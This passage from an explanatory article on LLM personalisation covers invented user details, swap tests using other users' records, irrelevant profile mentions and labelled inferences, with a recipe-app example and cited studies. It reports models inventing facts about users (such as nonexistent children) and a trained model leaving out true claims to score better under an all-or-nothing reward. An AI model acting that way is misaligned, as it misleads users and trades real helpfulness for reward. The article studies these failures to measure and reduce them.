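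Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.60. Sun and colleagues call this an inversion, but describe it as exploratory because the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. Without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the correlation calculated from the published figures weakens to −0.33. It is therefore safer to conclude that self-reports are useless for choosing between models than that they rank models in reverse.

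Self-reports are more useful for comparing answers from the same model. For Qwen3.6 Plus, the audit was fairly good at separating answers with more invention from those with less (an AUROC of 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5), but for Qwen3-8B it was little better than guessing (0.58). With a model like Qwen3.6 Plus, a developer could use the audit to decide which answers to review first.

### Invented detail and empty text

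Suppose a recipe app has a user who is vegetarian, is allergic to peanuts, has 20 minutes to cook on weekdays and owns a hob but no oven. The record also says that the user is a teacher and has a cat called Miso. The app's database has a chickpea curry that takes 15 minutes on the hob and contains no meat or peanuts. On a Tuesday, the user asks what to cook:

| Answer | Faithful | Specific |
|---|---|---|
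| "Make the chickpea curry. It needs no oven, and your children will love it." | No, the record mentions no children | Yes |
| "Something quick with plenty of vegetables would be a good choice." | Yes | No |
| "Make the chickpea curry. It takes 15 minutes, needs no oven and contains no meat or peanuts." | Yes | Yes |

The third answer is possible because the app has the facts the question requires. Specificity and faithfulness conflict only when those facts are missing, as with the letter of recommendation. Code can often detect this before the model runs by checking whether the necessary fields are filled in. If they aren't, the product should ask the user for the missing facts, because rewording the prompt can't supply them.

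Invented details can still be generic. One description of a user's home in the test included "warm lighting, comfortable seating, a few plants". Nothing the user said supports these details, and they would fit many homes. The user may still find the description accurate because of the Barnum effect.

Training a model not to invent facts can also make it leave out true ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model by rewarding long answers only if every claim had support, with a small penalty for thin answers. On questions from FACTS Grounding, the share of answers without an unsupported claim rose from 35.0% to 82.3%, but the average number of claims fell from 14.2 to 6.2. The share of claims with support rose from 85.2% to 95.4%, so the average number of supported claims per answer fell from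 about 12.1 to 5.9. An all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for the correct claims in an answer with one mistake, so the model scores better by leaving out anything doubtful. The test also counted a refusal with no claims as a correct answer.

Shorter text doesn't always contain less correct information, though. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), similar training cut the average number of claims in a set of biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Most of the original claims were wrong, so the model could drop more than half of them and lose almost no correct information. Counting supported claims per answer, as Gupta did, shows whether shorter answers have lost correct information or mostly wrong claims.

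### Giving the model someone else's records

The swap tests on research papers and exam feedback exchanged finished texts. A developer can also exchange the user's records before the model writes and measure whether the output gets worse. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Less Is Personal* with six tasks, such as writing a headline the way a particular author would. Each record pairs a situation with what the user did, such as an article with the headline they gave it.

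They measured how much the records raised the probability that a model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigned to the user's real answer. The gains below are in log-probability per token, compared with giving the model no records:

| Records in the prompt | Gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 | 100% |
| Similar records from other users | 0.024 | 59% |
| The user's own, with actions paired with the wrong situations | 0.018 | 44% |
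| Records from random users | 0.012 | 29% |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 | 12% |

The *matched replacements* in the second row are the most informative control. They resemble the original records in task, subject, length and relevance to the request, but software chose them without using information about what the other person did. They keep 59% of the gain, so more than half of what looks like personalisation comes from having a relevant example, whoever wrote it. The other 41% depends on the records being this user's.

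Replacing a user's records with those of random users changes the subject as well as the person, so the larger drop in performance would overstate how personal the output is. Swapping the whole profile removes nearly all the gain from personalisation. This shows that the model uses the profile, but it is the least useful test of why the profile helps. It is still a good first test for a product, because if the output is just as good with a stranger's profile, the model is probably ignoring the user.

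Liu and colleagues found suitable matches for only 87.5% of the records and gave no margins of error for these gains. The effects on the quality of the results were also small. On a scale where the user's own records score 100, matched replacements scored 99.1 and a whole-profile swap scored 98.0.

More records can also make the output worse. When Liu and colleagues used the same number of records for every request, five gave the best quality. With ten, the share of results worse than those produced with no records rose from 23.2% to 31.7%.

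### True facts that the question doesn't need

The recipe app could also answer, "As a teacher with a cat called Miso, you'll enjoy the chickpea curry." This passes a faithfulness check because both facts are in the record. It also does well on a count of user facts, and a reader could easily match it to the right user in a swap test. But the job and the cat are irrelevant to dinner, and the answer leaves out the allergy.

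In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions whose answers don't depend on who asks. One user, a retired police officer, asked how GDP differs from GNP. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained the difference correctly, then added that GDP measures an economy's health much as crime statistics measure a city's safety, "given your background as a retired police officer".

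An LLM judge rated each answer from 1 (heavy use of irrelevant details) to 5 (none), and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 100. With a user profile in the prompt, the averages ranged from 10.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 97.3 for GPT-5.4 mini. These are not percentages of answers, but if all ratings were whole numbers, at least 78% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers must have received a 1 or 2, compared with at most 4% of GPT-5.4 mini's.

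The ranking of the models is less certain. In the main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.1 with both a profile and earlier conversations in the prompt. In a later test of what appears to be the same setting, it scored 20.0, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Two other studies confirm that the problem is widespread. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) scored how well GPT-4o-mini avoided unnecessary personal references on unrelated questions. Its score fell from 99.9 without memory to between 38 and 78 with four memory systems, partly because these systems retrieved something even when nothing was relevant. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen et al., 2026) reports a median failure rate of 53% across 18 models, but the researchers searched for questions that would provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

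A *relevance check* asks whether the question calls for each user fact. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) offers three labels that would suit one. For the dinner question, they could work like this:

- *Ignore:* the cat and the job. The answer should not mention them.
- *Support:* a liking for Sichuan food, if the record had one. The answer may use it.
- *Dominate:* the vegetarian diet and the peanut allergy. The answer must respect them, even if it doesn't mention them.

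The last label matters because a model that ignored the user altogether would do well on a check for irrelevant facts alone. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore include 100 questions that require the stored facts. GPT-5.2 was best at leaving out irrelevant facts, but Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using the necessary ones.

For a product with a few known kinds of question, the simplest solution is to let code choose which fields the model sees. If the fact set for dinner questions doesn't include the cat, Miso, an ordinary validator can catch any mention of it as an unsupported claim. In an open-ended chat, a model has to judge relevance. Wang and colleagues had each model first consider whether it needed the profile, which raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 15.6 to 91.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 21.5 to 81.0.

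Some unnecessary mentions of profile details do no harm. People rated the answers 3.4 out of 5 for usefulness with a profile and 3.1 without one, even though the profile roughly halved the average relevance score. Some users may enjoy the comparison with crime statistics. But another of Haiku's answers brought up the user's anxiety and lack of sleep while explaining a balance sheet, which is much harder to defend.

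### When a guess is welcome

Personalisation often requires inference, because users don't state every preference. If the recipe app's user has saved nine curries, "you seem to like curry, since you've saved nine" is a labelled inference. It gives the evidence, and the user can correct it. "You probably have children" is still an invention, because adding "probably" doesn't supply evidence. A validator should require each inference to be worded as an inference and to cite records that make it likely.

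The app should also store inferences separately from what the user said. Otherwise, a guess enters the record and the validator will accept it as fact next time. In a small trial with two fictional users, Sun and colleagues had models update a memory over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 ended up with an average of 125 inferred attributes per user. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after one user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The prompt discouraged deletion but allowed the model to remove entries that a new message contradicted.

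In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to rate 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their chat histories. Each inference had a confidence score and links to the messages behind it. The average comfort rating was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 people were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One complained that the system had treated a single request as a habit.

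Participants considered 166 of the inferences accurate, but thought 23 of those were not useful for the system to know. They were more comfortable with the AI platform itself using the information (an average rating of 3.75) than with advertisers using it (2.58). The sample is small and most participants used such models daily, so other people may be less comfortable.

Guessing makes most sense when the user has asked for it or can easily correct it. A bad guess about someone's taste in curry spoils one dinner, and the user may even enjoy a wrong description of their home. But if a letter of recommendation includes an invented claim that the applicant mentored junior colleagues, an employer may ask about it. The model should leave a marked gap in the letter for the user to fill in.
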